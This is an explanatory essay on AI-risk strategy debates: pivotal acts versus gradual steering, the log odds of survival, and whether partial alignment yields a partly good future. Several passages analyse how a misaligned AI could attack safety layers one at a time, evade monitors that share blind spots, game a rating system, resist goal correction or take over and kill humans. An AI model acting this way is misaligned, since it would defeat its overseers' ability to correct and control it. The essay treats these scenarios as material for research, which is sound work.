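Kulveit protested that he had never said heroism makes no difference, and that he didn't want anyone to throw away the details. Every strategist has to simplify a very complex situation, and he wanted more of the simplifications to keep their quantities continuous. He was glad that some people were looking for a pivotal act, although he expected them to fail, at least for now. He wanted many other people to try something else.

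Later that month the two argued again under Critch's essay on pivotal processes. Bensinger distinguished what usually happens from what is necessary. He argued that if humanity must carry out a pivotal act or die, it doesn't matter how often single events change the course of history. He compared the act to a specific key for a specific lock. He also objected to Critch's attempt to make the idea less respectable. He argued that even someone who sees only a 10 percent chance that humanity will need a pivotal act should want people to be able to discuss one.

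Kulveit put the chance that a deliberately planned pivotal act would be the solution at about 2 to 5 percent. Bensinger gave about the same figure for pivotal processes, assuming that something does save the future. Bensinger also proposed that each side publicly treat the other's idea as an option worth evaluating.

### Steering forces

Kulveit's alternative starts with a direction in which someone would like the world to move. They then list the types of force that could move it that way, such as profit, culture or the usefulness of a technology, and what could exert those forces, such as a single engineer, a whole culture or a useful piece of mathematics. Four directions, four types of force and four things that could exert them give 64 combinations to compare.

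For instance, the direction might be toward every developer testing its models for deception before releasing them. An engineer could write a test so cheap that companies run it to avoid embarrassing failures, and the profit motive would then push developers in that direction. Kulveit's own example was that developers may increasingly want parts of alignment for commercial reasons, because aligned systems perform better or because alignment theory helps them design competitive ones. He thought this more likely than not, but said he was not claiming that these commercial incentives would be enough for safety.

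He complained that the guarded definition of "pivotal act" rules out even considering such measures. One of his examples was a process with an 80 percent chance of making 20 percent of AI developers per year take safety seriously. If it works, and each year a fifth of the remaining careless developers start to take safety seriously, about a third are still careless after five years and about a tenth after ten. That would be a great improvement in most industries, but it would not satisfy Yudkowsky, who thinks that one careless developer is enough to destroy the world.

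Kulveit and Bensinger also disagreed about how history would unfold if it went well. Kulveit drew the world's present course as a line heading for catastrophe, with a second line bending smoothly away from it. He asked whether Bensinger meant that no such smooth turn exists, or only that people will not make one without deliberate effort. He found the first claim highly implausible and the second plausible. He thought the forces could become strong enough to turn the course without any event that people would recognise as important at the time.

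A smooth process can still have an all-or-nothing result. A commenter under *Continuity Assumptions* noted that a slight change to one setting of a completely continuous system can make its long-run outcome jump. For example, a ball might start one centimetre down the wrong side of a ridge, with its distance from the top doubling every second. At the start, a push of just over one centimetre would send it down the other side. After five seconds the push would have to be more than 32 centimetres, and after ten seconds more than ten metres.

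If AI risk is like the ball, Kulveit can be right that small forces are enough early on, and Bensinger can be right that only a drastic act will work later. So a person who thinks the outcome is binary doesn't have to believe in pivotal acts. But someone who recommends small forces has to say whether it is still early enough for them to work.

### Leaving the acute risk period

Raemon, who wrote the original post, didn't necessarily disagree with Kulveit and described himself as confused about how to think about pivotal acts. He thought that people who dislike the idea should stop using the term instead of watering it down. But he wanted to keep one part of the idea, that humanity has to get out of the "acute risk period", when somebody could build an AI that destroys the world and nothing reliably prevents it.

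Many vague plans sound helpful, he wrote, but would not end that period, and many of them would fail even if people carried them all out. A company might publish its safety tests, a government might fund alignment research and a university might train more researchers. All three would be welcome, but a developer that ignored the tests and the research could still build the dangerous AI. Raemon allowed that a plan may not have to be sufficient on its own, but asked that it at least belong to a set of plans that together could succeed.

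Kulveit accepted most of this, including that it is worth asking what safe outcome a plan implies. He disagreed only with the assumption that many small changes generally don't add up. The two positions are closer than the argument over the term suggests. Both men would reject a list of good deeds that leaves the careless developer free to proceed, but would consider a set of moderate measures that stops it.

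Another commenter under the post was gloomier about what such a set would contain, and imagined a map on which AI becomes more capable towards the top. Near the bottom, everything is safe and nothing is amazing. Further up, good and bad uses overlap and more and more paths lead to extinction, until the map is black except for a few tiny green points. People would reach those points mostly by not building AGI.

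### The station in numbers

Kulveit measured safety in "bits", and one bit can stand for halving the probability of disaster. Suppose a station has five independent layers of defence, each of which fails one time in ten. All five fail together one time in 100,000. Each layer contributes about 3.3 bits, for a total of about 16.6. If firefighters save the station in half of the cases where all five layers fail, they add one bit. On these figures, Kulveit is right that most of the safety comes from the layers of defence.

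These figures assume that the layers fail independently. If a shared cause defeats all five layers one time in a hundred, the risk of disaster is about one in a hundred, roughly a thousand times higher than with independent layers. Adding five more layers of the same kind would barely reduce that risk, but halving the frequency of the shared cause would halve it. The firefighters also matter more, because a team that could rescue the station nine times out of ten would contribute a third of the total protection, adding 3.3 bits to the layers' 6.6.

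Shared causes of failure are a practical problem for nuclear engineers. *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2021) recounts how a single tsunami flooded the basement equipment that distributed electricity at four of Fukushima Daiichi's six reactors. For about two weeks afterwards, most American reactor-safety experts believed the spent-fuel pool above reactor 4 must be on fire, because they had seen a hydrogen explosion in a building whose reactor held no fuel. Specialists had trouble working out which defences had failed, even in a field with decades of experience.

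Defences against AI can also fail from a shared cause. If a company uses one copy of a model to monitor another, both copies may have the same blind spots. A company that falls behind its rivals may cut its testing, its monitoring and its security all at once.

A misaligned AI would also differ from a tsunami because it could search for weaknesses. If it had to break all five layers at once, it would need 100,000 attempts on average. If it could attack them one at a time and keep its gains, it would need an average of ten attempts per layer, or fifty in all. Engineers who expect an intelligent opponent therefore have to detect early attempts and restore each layer before the next attack.

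Another weakness of the analogy is that one station's layers of defence do not prevent an accident at a careless station nearby. If nine AI developers each run a one-in-100,000 risk of destroying the world and a tenth runs a one-in-ten risk, the total risk is still about one in ten. Unlike safeguards inside a laboratory, steering forces such as law and profit could in principle influence the tenth developer, but they would have to do so in time.

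Extra measures also don't always add protection the way a station's safety layers do. A disaster at a station requires every layer to fail, whereas a plan whose steps must all succeed fails if any one of them does. Bensinger objected to complicated plans on these grounds, saying they tend to accumulate points of failure. A plan of twenty steps that each succeed 95 percent of the time works only about 36 percent of the time.

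Kulveit's own suggested goal would be hard to achieve. He wanted to keep the world on a course where no single AI can ever kill everyone, as none could when he was writing. A commenter pointed out that this requires many separate defences. People would need protection against hostile nanobots before a rogue AI could deploy them, and against engineered plagues, attacks on power grids, the takeover of military hardware and tricks that start a nuclear war. Some of these defences may be harder to build than the weapons they would stop. Others require militaries to trust an AI with the computers that control nuclear weapons, which they probably won't do.

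If there are seven such dangers and each defence holds with 90 percent probability, the chance that all seven hold is 48 percent. The commenter granted that humanity would probably survive if one defence failed, unless it was the one against nanobots, so the chance of survival could be higher. Kulveit's analogy is much more reassuring where several measures guard against the same danger than where each guards against a different one.

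### Does the term cause the pessimism?

In a comment on *Continuity Assumptions*, Kulveit called thinking in pivotal acts one of the root causes that lead people to see "discontinuities everywhere". In the essay itself, he traced the disagreement to researchers' intuitions about continuity. He guessed that these come more from how researchers do mathematics than from observing the world, and that single observations hardly change them. If he is right, the term "pivotal act" can reinforce these intuitions but probably didn't create them.

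Bensinger said his reasoning runs the other way. He starts from the belief that AGI is an invention, and that inventions go from not working to working at a particular time. He also believes that general intelligence applies very widely. A machine that can multiply two-digit and four-digit numbers can probably multiply three-digit ones. Humans can do chemistry even though they evolved no special part of the brain for it, and an AI that became excellent at physics could likewise become good at chemistry. From this he concludes that AGI will be a sudden and enormous danger, and only then that people will have to act fast and decisively.

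Kulveit was not satisfied, because people like Bensinger expect sharp changes in the design of AI systems, in what a single system can do, and in the events that might save the world. He thought these expectations were more correlated than they should be and suspected a hidden factor behind them. Bensinger answered that no hidden factor was needed, since sudden danger calls for a sudden response. Both explanations predict the correlation, so it cannot show which is right.

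The term "pivotal act" can't have given Yudkowsky his expectation of sudden danger. The Arbital page on pivotal acts dates from 2015, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) cites a 2008 work of his among the accounts in which AI systems rapidly seize control. The term may still have influenced people who learned the subject from him. Kulveit suspected that the intuition was mostly Yudkowsky's own and that others had accepted it because of his arguments. Kulveit has since complained that too many alignment researchers practise imagining what Yudkowsky would advise, and end up thinking in a crude version of his categories.

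Nobody seems to have tested whether the term "pivotal act" narrows people's thinking. A researcher could explain pivotal acts to one of two similar groups, ask both to propose ways of reducing AI risk, and compare the proposals.

Pessimism about institutions probably explains the disagreement over pivotal acts better than the term "pivotal act" does. Critch and Yudkowsky both fear unchecked AI projects, but Critch rejects the single decisive act because he expects outsiders to help.

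Beliefs about continuity also affect this question. Kulveit wrote that people who expect a sudden takeoff usually imagine it happening under politics much like today's. If AI changes the world gradually, politics will have become strange before the most dangerous systems exist, and today's governments may be a poor guide to how later ones will behave. Those later governments could be better or worse at dealing with AI.

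The COVID pandemic, which had made Christiano more pessimistic, gave Kulveit some grounds for hope. He pointed out that governments' first responses had ranged from "highly incompetent" in the United States to "quite competent" in Taiwan. A critic replied that experience with SARS might explain much of the difference. No country will have been through an earlier AGI, so a good response that depended on such experience would be weak evidence of how governments would handle AGI. The variation does show that incompetence isn't inevitable, but one government that tolerates a reckless developer is enough to prolong the acute risk period.

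Kulveit also thought that people who are nearly certain of doom have more reason to gamble. An act that saves the world one time in ten and otherwise ends in catastrophe is attractive to someone who puts humanity's chances without it at 1 percent, but reckless to someone who puts them at 50 percent. Bensinger agreed with the general point but denied that it described him. He said he wanted a pivotal act because he thought the problem required one, not as a desperate gamble.

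### A failure with no decisive moment

The continuous view also allows for catastrophe. In 2022 Kulveit imagined a world of well-aligned AIs in which humans end up powerless, and in January 2025 he and several colleagues developed the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argued that even incremental progress in AI could lead to an existential catastrophe, as people slowly lose influence over the systems that run their societies. Present trends and incentives would be enough to cause this, without any single transformative advance or openly hostile AI.

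*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one version of this, in which businesses adopt capable AI widely, people lose their jobs, and eventually they cannot afford what they need to live. No single agent causes the harm and no one intends it. In this account, though, smaller disruptions weaken society until a critical event sets off the catastrophe. A slow decline may therefore still end suddenly, and an observer who noticed only the last event would mistake the cause of the catastrophe.

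Layers of defence around each AI would do little here, because every AI might be doing exactly what its owner wants. The steering forces Kulveit hoped to use could also make things worse. The desire for profit that may lead a company to build more reliable AI also leads it to replace its workers with that AI. Kulveit and his colleagues did not expect the problem to correct itself. They called for international coordination, comprehensive regulation and major social interventions, which together come close to the scale of change Critch wanted.

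*Why do we need social singularity?* points out that scenarios of this type also assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. People might interrupt it. Mass unemployment would be hard to miss, and voters who still had influence could demand limits on AI. But they might wait until employers no longer needed their labour and governments no longer needed their taxes, and by then their demands would carry much less weight.

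In a later exchange, a critic told Kulveit that the problem would not threaten humanity's existence if developers could align each AI with an individual person, because people would then have capable AIs to look after their interests. Kulveit answered that it is mostly companies, states and other organisations that develop and deploy AI, and he thinks these serve human interests much less faithfully than they seem to. If he is right, most people could lose control of their future to the organisations that own the AIs, even if developers solve alignment in the sense of making AIs do what their users intend.

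## What a small gain in the odds of survival is worth

Someone who sees humanity's survival of AI as all-or-nothing can still measure small improvements in the odds. Yudkowsky proposed a way to do this in his April 2022 post "Death with Dignity". He thought humanity was not going to solve alignment, and he saw that people found this discouraging, since doubling such poor chances would only take them "from 0% to 0%". He suggested that people aim instead to help humanity die with more dignity, which he measured by the log odds of survival.

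He published the post on April Fools' Day, and in its last answer he pretends that it was all a joke. Bensinger later explained, in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, that only the title and that answer were jokes.

### Bits of dignity

Raising the chance of survival from 1 percent to 2 percent slightly more than doubles the odds, from 1:99 to 2:98. If a probability p is scored as log₂(p / (1 − p)), each doubling of the odds adds one unit, called a bit.

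| Change in the chance of survival | Percentage points gained | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 0.1 | 1.00 |
| 1% to 2% | 1 | 1.01 |
| 50% to 51% | 1 | 0.06 |
| 50% to 66.7% | 16.7 | 1.00 |
| 98% to 99% | 1 | 1.01 |

Raising the chance of survival from 1 to 2 percent adds about 18 times as many bits of log-odds as raising it from 50 to 51 percent. But each is a gain of one percentage point, which saves 80 million lives on average if eight billion people are alive.

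Yudkowsky's main example was the work of Chris Olah, who tries to find out what happens inside neural networks. Yudkowsky expected that this work might, at best, let somebody at DeepMind warn the managers that an AI in training could be planning to deceive them. The managers would ask what to do, be told that nobody knew, and carry on because other companies were close behind. He thought everyone would still die, but with more dignity than if nobody had looked.

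He also had a practical reason for measuring progress this way. He thought that if humanity survived, it would be because his picture of the problem was wrong in some helpful way that nobody had predicted. People could use such luck only if they had already done the research, built the teams and kept their judgement.

### Which measure to use

Log odds work well for sharing out credit when survival depends on many things. Suppose survival requires ten independent conditions, each with a 50 percent chance of holding. The chance that all ten hold is about 0.1 percent. A project that guarantees one of them doubles that chance to 0.2 percent, a gain of only a tenth of a percentage point. If nine more projects guarantee the other conditions one by one, the last raises the chance from 50 percent to 100. Counting percentage points would give half the credit to the last project and almost none to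 the first, although each doubled the chance. In log odds, doubling a low probability adds almost exactly one bit.

Probability is a better measure than log odds for choosing between gambles. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post compared a flat 0.5 percent chance of survival with a coin toss that leaves the chance at either 0.1 percent or 1 percent. The coin toss is better because it gives a 0.55 percent chance overall. But its average log odds are about 0.66 bits lower, so someone who maximised average log odds would refuse it. That person would also avoid learning whether the true chance was 0.1 or 1 percent, because finding out would lower the average by about 0.8 bits, even though it would make no one less safe.

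A reply to the commenter compared log odds to a gambler's rule of staking only part of the bankroll. A bet with a 51 percent chance of doubling the bankroll and a 49 percent chance of losing all of it is slightly favourable on average, but a gambler who takes it ten times in a row has about a 1 in 840 chance of not going broke. On this account, log odds are a good short-term target for people who expect many later chances to make small improvements and no chance of one large gain, though in the long run they should still care about the probability itself. A pivotal act would be one large gain, so log odds suit people who no longer expect one.

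### Against desperate acts

Kulveit noted that people who are nearly certain of doom are tempted to gamble, and much of Yudkowsky's post argues against such gambles. Some people choose a clever scheme and act as if it will work, reasoning that everyone is dead otherwise. Yudkowsky answered that they rarely stop at one convenient assumption. Someone who makes three independent assumptions, each with a 20 percent chance of being true, is planning for a world with a probability of 0.8 percent.

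He also thought that plans for AGI do much worse in practice than they look on paper. He would give a scheme perhaps a 50 percent chance if it looked certain to work even to him, and no chance if it looked 40 percent likely to work. He thought such schemes usually do harm, partly because their inventors dismiss objections by saying that everyone is doomed anyway.

He made a similar argument against breaking ordinary moral rules, and wrote that his ethics "aren't for sale at the price point of failure." Robbing a bank to help the poor looks good only to someone who ignores most of the consequences, such as what happens when other people do the same. Exaggerating how much hope is left might bring in money, but then nobody would believe the liars when an opportunity came that required people to work together.

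This rules out extreme acts that would fail, and Yudkowsky believes that in real life all of them would. It applies less to an act that would save the world. One commenter argued that people should break moral rules for a gain as small as 1 in 100,000. Another replied that most people who think they have found such a gain are mistaken, often about whether the act helps or harms. That is a good reason for individuals to distrust their own schemes, but it is less likely to restrain a laboratory confident in its plan, which is the kind Critch was worried about.

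### A threshold in an unknown place

Using the score means assuming that people know how much a step changes the odds of survival. Whether small steps change the odds at all is a separate question, which the existence of a sharp threshold doesn't settle. The calculation below is only an illustration, because nobody can measure alignment work in such units.

Suppose that alignment succeeds if the total amount of useful work, x, reaches a threshold T, and fails completely if it doesn't. Nobody knows T, so the chance of success is the probability that T is at most x. If T is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, then 20 units of work give a 20 percent chance of success and 21 units give 21 percent. Each extra unit adds one percentage point, even though the outcome is all-or-nothing.

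Now suppose people are fairly sure that T is close to 100. Their beliefs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about two-thirds of the probability lies between 85 and 115. The step from 20 to 21 then adds about 2 in 100 million to the chance of success, while going from 20 to 100 adds 50 percentage points. A small step becomes valuable only once other people's work has brought the total close to the threshold. The step from 99 to 100, for example, adds nearly three percentage points.

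Both cases have the same sharp threshold, but small steps are worth taking in one and almost worthless in the other. An all-or-nothing strategy is therefore justified only if we are confident that the threshold exists and is far away.

It needs a great deal of confidence. If someone gives 90 percent weight to the distant threshold and 10 percent to the evenly spread one, the step from 20 to 21 adds a tenth of a percentage point, about 47,000 times as much as under the distant threshold alone. This figure gives the convenient case only a tenth of the weight, so using it doesn't mean acting as if that case were true, which Yudkowsky warned against.

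A leap may still be a better use of resources. A project might take the same resources as the small step and either bring the work from 20 to 115 or achieve nothing. For a person with the mixed beliefs, a project with a 1 in 100 chance of working adds about 0.84 percentage points to the odds of survival, much more than the small step. With a 1 in 1,000 chance, it adds about 0.084 points, slightly less than the small step. So people who reject small steps also need a realistic estimate of how often leaps work and how much damage a failed one does.

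Log odds would be a poor guide here. The step from 20 to 21 adds about 0.53 bits under the distant threshold but only about 0.09 bits under the evenly spread one, where it raises the chance of survival far more.

The calculation also assumes that each piece of work raises x. Yudkowsky has often complained that most alignment research will be no use with a superintelligence. A paper that is no use leaves x at 20, so it would be worthless wherever the threshold was.

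### How little would count as success

In the preamble to *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept an AGI that carried out a pivotal task with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He didn't ask for a proof of safety or an AI that shared every human value, and he would count alignment as solved if anyone survived. He also thought a developer who could make an AGI less than almost certain to kill everyone could probably get that risk under 5 percent with only slightly more effort.

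That expectation implies a very steep slope. Going from a 50 percent chance of survival to 95 percent takes about 4.2 bits, and going from 1 percent to 95 percent takes almost 11. Yudkowsky thinks nearly all of the difficulty comes before the last part of the increase.

But a steep slope only makes the threshold sharp. Someone could agree with him about the slope without knowing where the threshold is, and small steps would still be worth taking. He has separate reasons for thinking the threshold is far away. He thought people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple methods that really work. Since they don't have that textbook, they have to find those methods before the first critical try.

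His example of such a method was the ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Researchers had spent decades using a more complicated function that worked much worse in large neural networks. The example supports his claim that simple answers can take a long time to find. Estimates of the distance are so uncertain because nobody can tell in advance whether a simple idea will take one year to find or thirty.

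MIRI (2024) later announced that it had shifted its focus from technical alignment research to public communication and policy. That makes sense for people who think the threshold is far away. A few more years of research at the current pace wouldn't reach it, but governments might be able to provide more time.

### Playing to outs

Jeffrey Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, took Yudkowsky's grim estimate as given, without offering his own, and kept the goal of raising the log odds of survival. He objected to the slogan "die with dignity", which made him think of a terminally ill patient accepting death. He reported that a leading alignment researcher had lost motivation after hearing Yudkowsky repeatedly say that every plan would fail.

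He preferred an expression from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A losing player looks for "outs", the cards that could still win the game, and plays to be ready if one turns up. If two of the forty cards left in the deck are outs, the player has a 5 percent chance of drawing one next.

Ladish didn't want people to stake everything on one unlikely scheme, and he thought most crazy or violent plans were bad. But he expected any workable plan to need several things to go right, and he thought it reasonable to work on one of them even if the others would probably not come together in time. This is like the case of the ten conditions, where the first project looks almost worthless when measured in percentage points.

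Commenters under *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* objected that a Magic player can work out which cards are left, while nobody knows all the outs in AI. Someone who sees only one way to gain time may take terrible risks for it and ruin better options they hadn't noticed. One commenter added that a destructive plan is much easier to carry out than a useful one, so the harm done by a few reckless readers could outweigh the good done by many sensible ones.

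Ladish replied that people drawn to rash plans tend to carry them out badly. He gave the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The example isn't very comforting, because the attack killed more than a dozen people. He also admitted that he didn't know of any outs and said he was working on things one might require.

### Luck and the kitchen sink

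Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, disagreed about the odds. In 2023 he argued that "success without dignity" was possible. He put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover at more than 10 percent even if the field of AI safety hardly grew and had no surprising insights. He thought that aligning AIs of roughly human ability might be easy or might be fiendishly hard. His view leaves some chance that people have already done nearly enough to reach the threshold.

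Karnofsky's hopeful scenario begins with developers aligning roughly human-level AIs, perhaps with fairly simple measures such as training some AIs to find faults in others. Aligned AIs would then greatly outnumber misaligned ones. Like Christiano, he hoped the aligned AIs would advance alignment research and demonstrate the danger to governments. He also thought they might fix security holes fast enough to contain a rogue AI, and that success at any one of these tasks might be enough.

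He considered three main objections: AI might race past the human level before this help arrived, even human-level AI might need dangerous ambitions to work, and a few misaligned AIs might cause a catastrophe despite being outnumbered. He thought each objection was less than 50 percent likely to be right. But if each has a 40 percent chance of being right and they are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is only about 22 percent. That is still consistent with his estimate of more than 10 percent.

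Karnofsky compared imperfect safety measures to a bednet with holes in it, which may still keep someone from catching malaria. He pointed out that even great successes, such as the eradication of smallpox, look chaotic up close. The smallpox comparison favors his argument, because vaccinators who failed in one district could try again. He also suspected that some people who wait for a brilliant breakthrough want to avoid unpleasant work, such as building a good reputation with regulators.

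MacAskill is even more optimistic. In the exchange under *A reply to MacAskill on “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, he gave 1 to 40 percent as an example of a high but not extremely high risk of AI takeover, and put his own estimate at 1 to 10 percent. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, understood him to mean about 5 percent. Shlegeris explained that MacAskill's optimism didn't come from trust in AI companies. Like Karnofsky, MacAskill thinks humanity could survive even if the companies aren't very careful. He recommends "everything and the kitchen sink", meaning many technical and political measures that each help a little.

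If ten measures each removed a tenth of the remaining risk, they would cut a 10 percent risk to about 3.5 percent, a gain of 1.6 bits. For someone who puts the chance of survival at 1 percent, the same gain would raise it only to 3 percent. This helps explain why one critic in the exchange said MacAskill's "easier wins" aren't wins at all. The critic didn't expect them to bring the risk of takeover below 50 percent.

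MacAskill's best argument is about the distant threshold. Defenders of the book had said that current alignment work is insufficient for a superintelligence, not irrelevant to it. MacAskill asked how they could be sure enough of this to conclude that only a global moratorium would make a meaningful difference, even on average. AIs close to the human level might help with the research, and other measures might buy time. The critic asked in return how anyone could be so sure that the work would be sufficient. But MacAskill doesn't need to be sure, because small measures are worth taking if they have a reasonable chance of being enough. The critic's question is a better argument against relying on small measures alone, and MacAskill's own list includes ways to slow the most rapid phase of AI progress.

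MacAskill also worries that the all-or-nothing message discourages people from taking small steps. He described a conversation with someone who took the risk of AI takeover very seriously and could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety. This person thought that "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, considered that impossible, and was annoyed to hear about it. MacAskill guessed that an article by Yudkowsky in TIME was largely responsible, but he offered no evidence beyond this one conversation.

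The estimates behind these positions differ widely, even within MIRI. When Bensinger surveyed its researchers in 2021, the five who replied put the risk at 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 percent. The table shows how much one more bit would add from each starting point.

| Estimate | Chance of avoiding disaster | Gain from one more bit |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2022 | Rounds to 0% | Less than half a percentage point |
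| Most pessimistic MIRI reply, 2021 | 2% | 1.9 points |
| Karnofsky, 2023, with little further effort | More than 10% | 8.2 points, starting from 10% |
| Least pessimistic MIRI reply, 2021 | 34% | 16.7 points |
| MacAskill, 2025 | 90–99% | 4.7 points from 90%, 0.5 from 99% |

The comparison is rough because these people were not all estimating the same disaster. But if a bit takes about the same effort whatever the starting odds, it is worth most to people who think things could go either way and least to those who are almost certain of doom or safety.

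## Whether a partly aligned AI would give a partly good future

The log odds of survival don't measure how good humanity's future would be. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI with most human values to cause a catastrophe, though others might hope it would bring about most of what people value. They still grant, in the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that alignment needn't be perfect.

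Both claims can be true because some errors are much safer than others. Developers who understood an AI well could choose which errors to tolerate. An AI they built to do what people mean and to let people correct it could start with a mistaken idea of human welfare and still turn out well. Yudkowsky and Soares think developers can't do this with today's methods, because training an AI doesn't teach them how it works.

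When today's AI behaves well 95 percent of the time, nobody knows why. Suppose two AIs each behave well in 95 of 100 tests. One wants people to flourish but is sometimes clumsy. The other wants high ratings from its users, which it usually gets by helping them. If both became more capable, the first would be more useful, but the second could take over the rating system and stop helping anyone.

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the same online resources, Yudkowsky and Soares deny that alignment is a single scale on which an AI can score 95 percent. They imagine a superintelligence that has every human value except a liking for novelty. It would find the best possible day and repeat it forever. They don't expect this to happen, since anyone skilled enough to load all the other values could probably also stop the AI before it finished. They think it more likely that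 an AI would have something like curiosity and a wish to conserve nature. People might call those drives humane, but the AI might conserve an edited version of humanity, just as human conservationists might remove mosquitoes that kill children from nature.

### What the goal leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when an incomplete goal does unlimited damage. In their model, the world has L attributes, and people always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so an AI that keeps raising some attributes must eventually lower others. The AI's goal includes only J of the attributes, where J is less than L, and it pursues that goal as far as it can.

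If the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the AI's goal ends at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the AI could still give up a little of it to get more of an attribute in its goal.

Their example is a system that recommends videos or posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100, so the best arrangement is 5 of each, for a total of 20. Suppose no amount can fall below zero, and the designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement. It ends with about 7.1 of each and nothing of the other two. The sum of revenue and engagement rises from 10 to 14.1, but total value falls from 20 to 14.1.

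That loss is limited because the missing attributes can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives two conditions under which there is no such limit:

1. For any level of utility, the feasible states at least that good form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
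2. At least one attribute missing from the goal can fall far enough.

When the first condition holds, pursuing the goal eventually brings utility down to any given level, however terrible, or below it, if a missing attribute can fall far enough for that. By the same theorem, if the first condition fails, some incomplete goal can be pursued to the limit while the world keeps returning to a tolerable state.

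How bad things get depends on the second condition. Forgetting the variety of restaurants leads at worst to dull food, while forgetting breathable air kills everyone. The theorem doesn't show that real developers will forget anything so important, and its results concern an AI that never stops optimising. In the recommender example, total value rises before it falls, so a weak or brief optimiser could do some good with the same goal.

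An AI can also go wrong by valuing something extra. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) contains a theorem about goals that give a little reward for a means, such as money, as well as for the end it serves. Suppose achieving the end earns an AI 100 points, but it then needs 1,000 steps to get another chance, so it averages about 0.1 points per step. If the designers mistakenly add 5 points, a twentieth of the reward for the end, for every step the AI spends holding on to the means, it earns far more by holding on forever and never achieving the end.

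### Correction and its conditions

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found two ways to avoid the loss. One is for the AI to leave every attribute outside its goal unchanged. If it also valued the attributes in its goal as people do, any gain by its own measure would be a gain for people. But the AI would have to avoid side effects on many things that nobody had listed, and they describe doing so as a difficult problem.

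People could also revise the goal at regular intervals, or switch the AI off. That isn't enough by itself, because between two checks an AI might destroy a huge amount of something valuable for a tiny gain in its score. In that worst case, the best policy is to switch it off at once and get nothing from it. But if the AI never wastes resources, and at each check people give it a goal made up of the attributes that matter most at that moment, then each small step makes the world better, provided people change the goal in time. If the AI accepts such revisions and also leaves everything outside its current goal alone, the process eventually reaches the best possible state.

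These results support the continuous view, since a series of incomplete goals can succeed where any one of them would fail. They also show that this view depends on the AI changing the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and on it not interfering with their ability to change its goal. Barak expects developers to maintain both conditions as AI improves, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect the conditions to fail once an AI is powerful enough to resist correction.

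### Averages and products

How much a flaw reduces the future's value also depends on how the parts of a good future combine. Suppose there are ten parts, such as health, freedom and friendship, each scored from 0 to 100 percent.

| Scores | Value as an average | Value as a product |
|---|---|---|
| All ten at 90% | 90% | 35% |
| Nine at 100%, one at 50% | 95% | 50% |
| Nine at 100%, one at 0% | 90% | 0% |

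Averaging the scores makes sense when goods can replace one another, as more music might make up for less painting, while multiplying them makes sense when goods depend on one another, since freedom is worth nothing to people who are dead. But if scores can fall below zero, one very low score can cancel out the rest even in an average. For example, nine parts at 100 percent and a tenth at −900 percent average to zero. The unlimited losses in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model can also occur when the values of the attributes are added together.

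The product also shows why Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish between an AI that has all human values at a low weight and one that has only some of them. Suppose people would be best off if a fixed budget were divided equally among the ten parts, but an AI divides it in proportion to how much it cares about each. If it cares about one part a tenth as much as each of the others, that part gets 1.1 percent of the budget instead of 10, and the product is still about 26 percent of the best possible. If it doesn't care about that part at all, the product is zero.

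*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) separates the chance that people avoid a near-worthless future from how good the future would be if they do. It treats that value as a product of many factors, so a future can score well on average across those factors and still fall far short of the best. A related post, *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, calls a moral view "easygoing" if it counts a wide range of futures as nearly as good as the best, and "fussy" if it doesn't.

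One commenter argued that this view is hard to act on. If a hundred factors multiply together, fixing one still leaves the future nearly worthless, because many others are wrong. MacAskill's collaborators could answer that there may be only a few factors, or that some improvements, such as better collective reasoning, would raise many at once.

People can hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal make a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. Yudkowsky and Soares would accept this, but they don't think today's developers can aim an AI's values in the same way.

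### Slight care for humans

An AI might value people, but only very slightly. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares mainly argued that an AI with no interest in humans would kill them. It could use the energy in living things and in the sun, and the Earth would freeze without sunlight. It would also have a reason to stop humans from building a rival superintelligence. He compared people to horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the car. Horses are still around because some people like having them. An AI that liked having people around would spare them too, but Soares thought it was almost as hard to make a fully capable AI care even a tiny bit about people, after it had reflected on its values, as to solve the whole alignment problem.

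Christiano replied under the post that an AI would give up very little by sparing people. He guessed that killing everyone would gain it between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, and that keeping the Earth habitable would delay its expansion by closer to a month than a year. If so, even a tiny preference about whether humans live could decide the outcome. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and societies spend far more than that on goals such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods whom most people don't believe in.

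He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 percent. AIs fighting one another might seize whatever they needed to win. A fairly weak AI might kill people because it couldn't control them otherwise, or an AI might simply dislike humans. Another commenter gave a 50 percent chance that a misaligned AI that took over would kill more than 99 percent of people and, if it did, a two-thirds chance that it would kill everyone, which makes extinction about one-third likely after such a takeover. The commenter later lowered both estimates.

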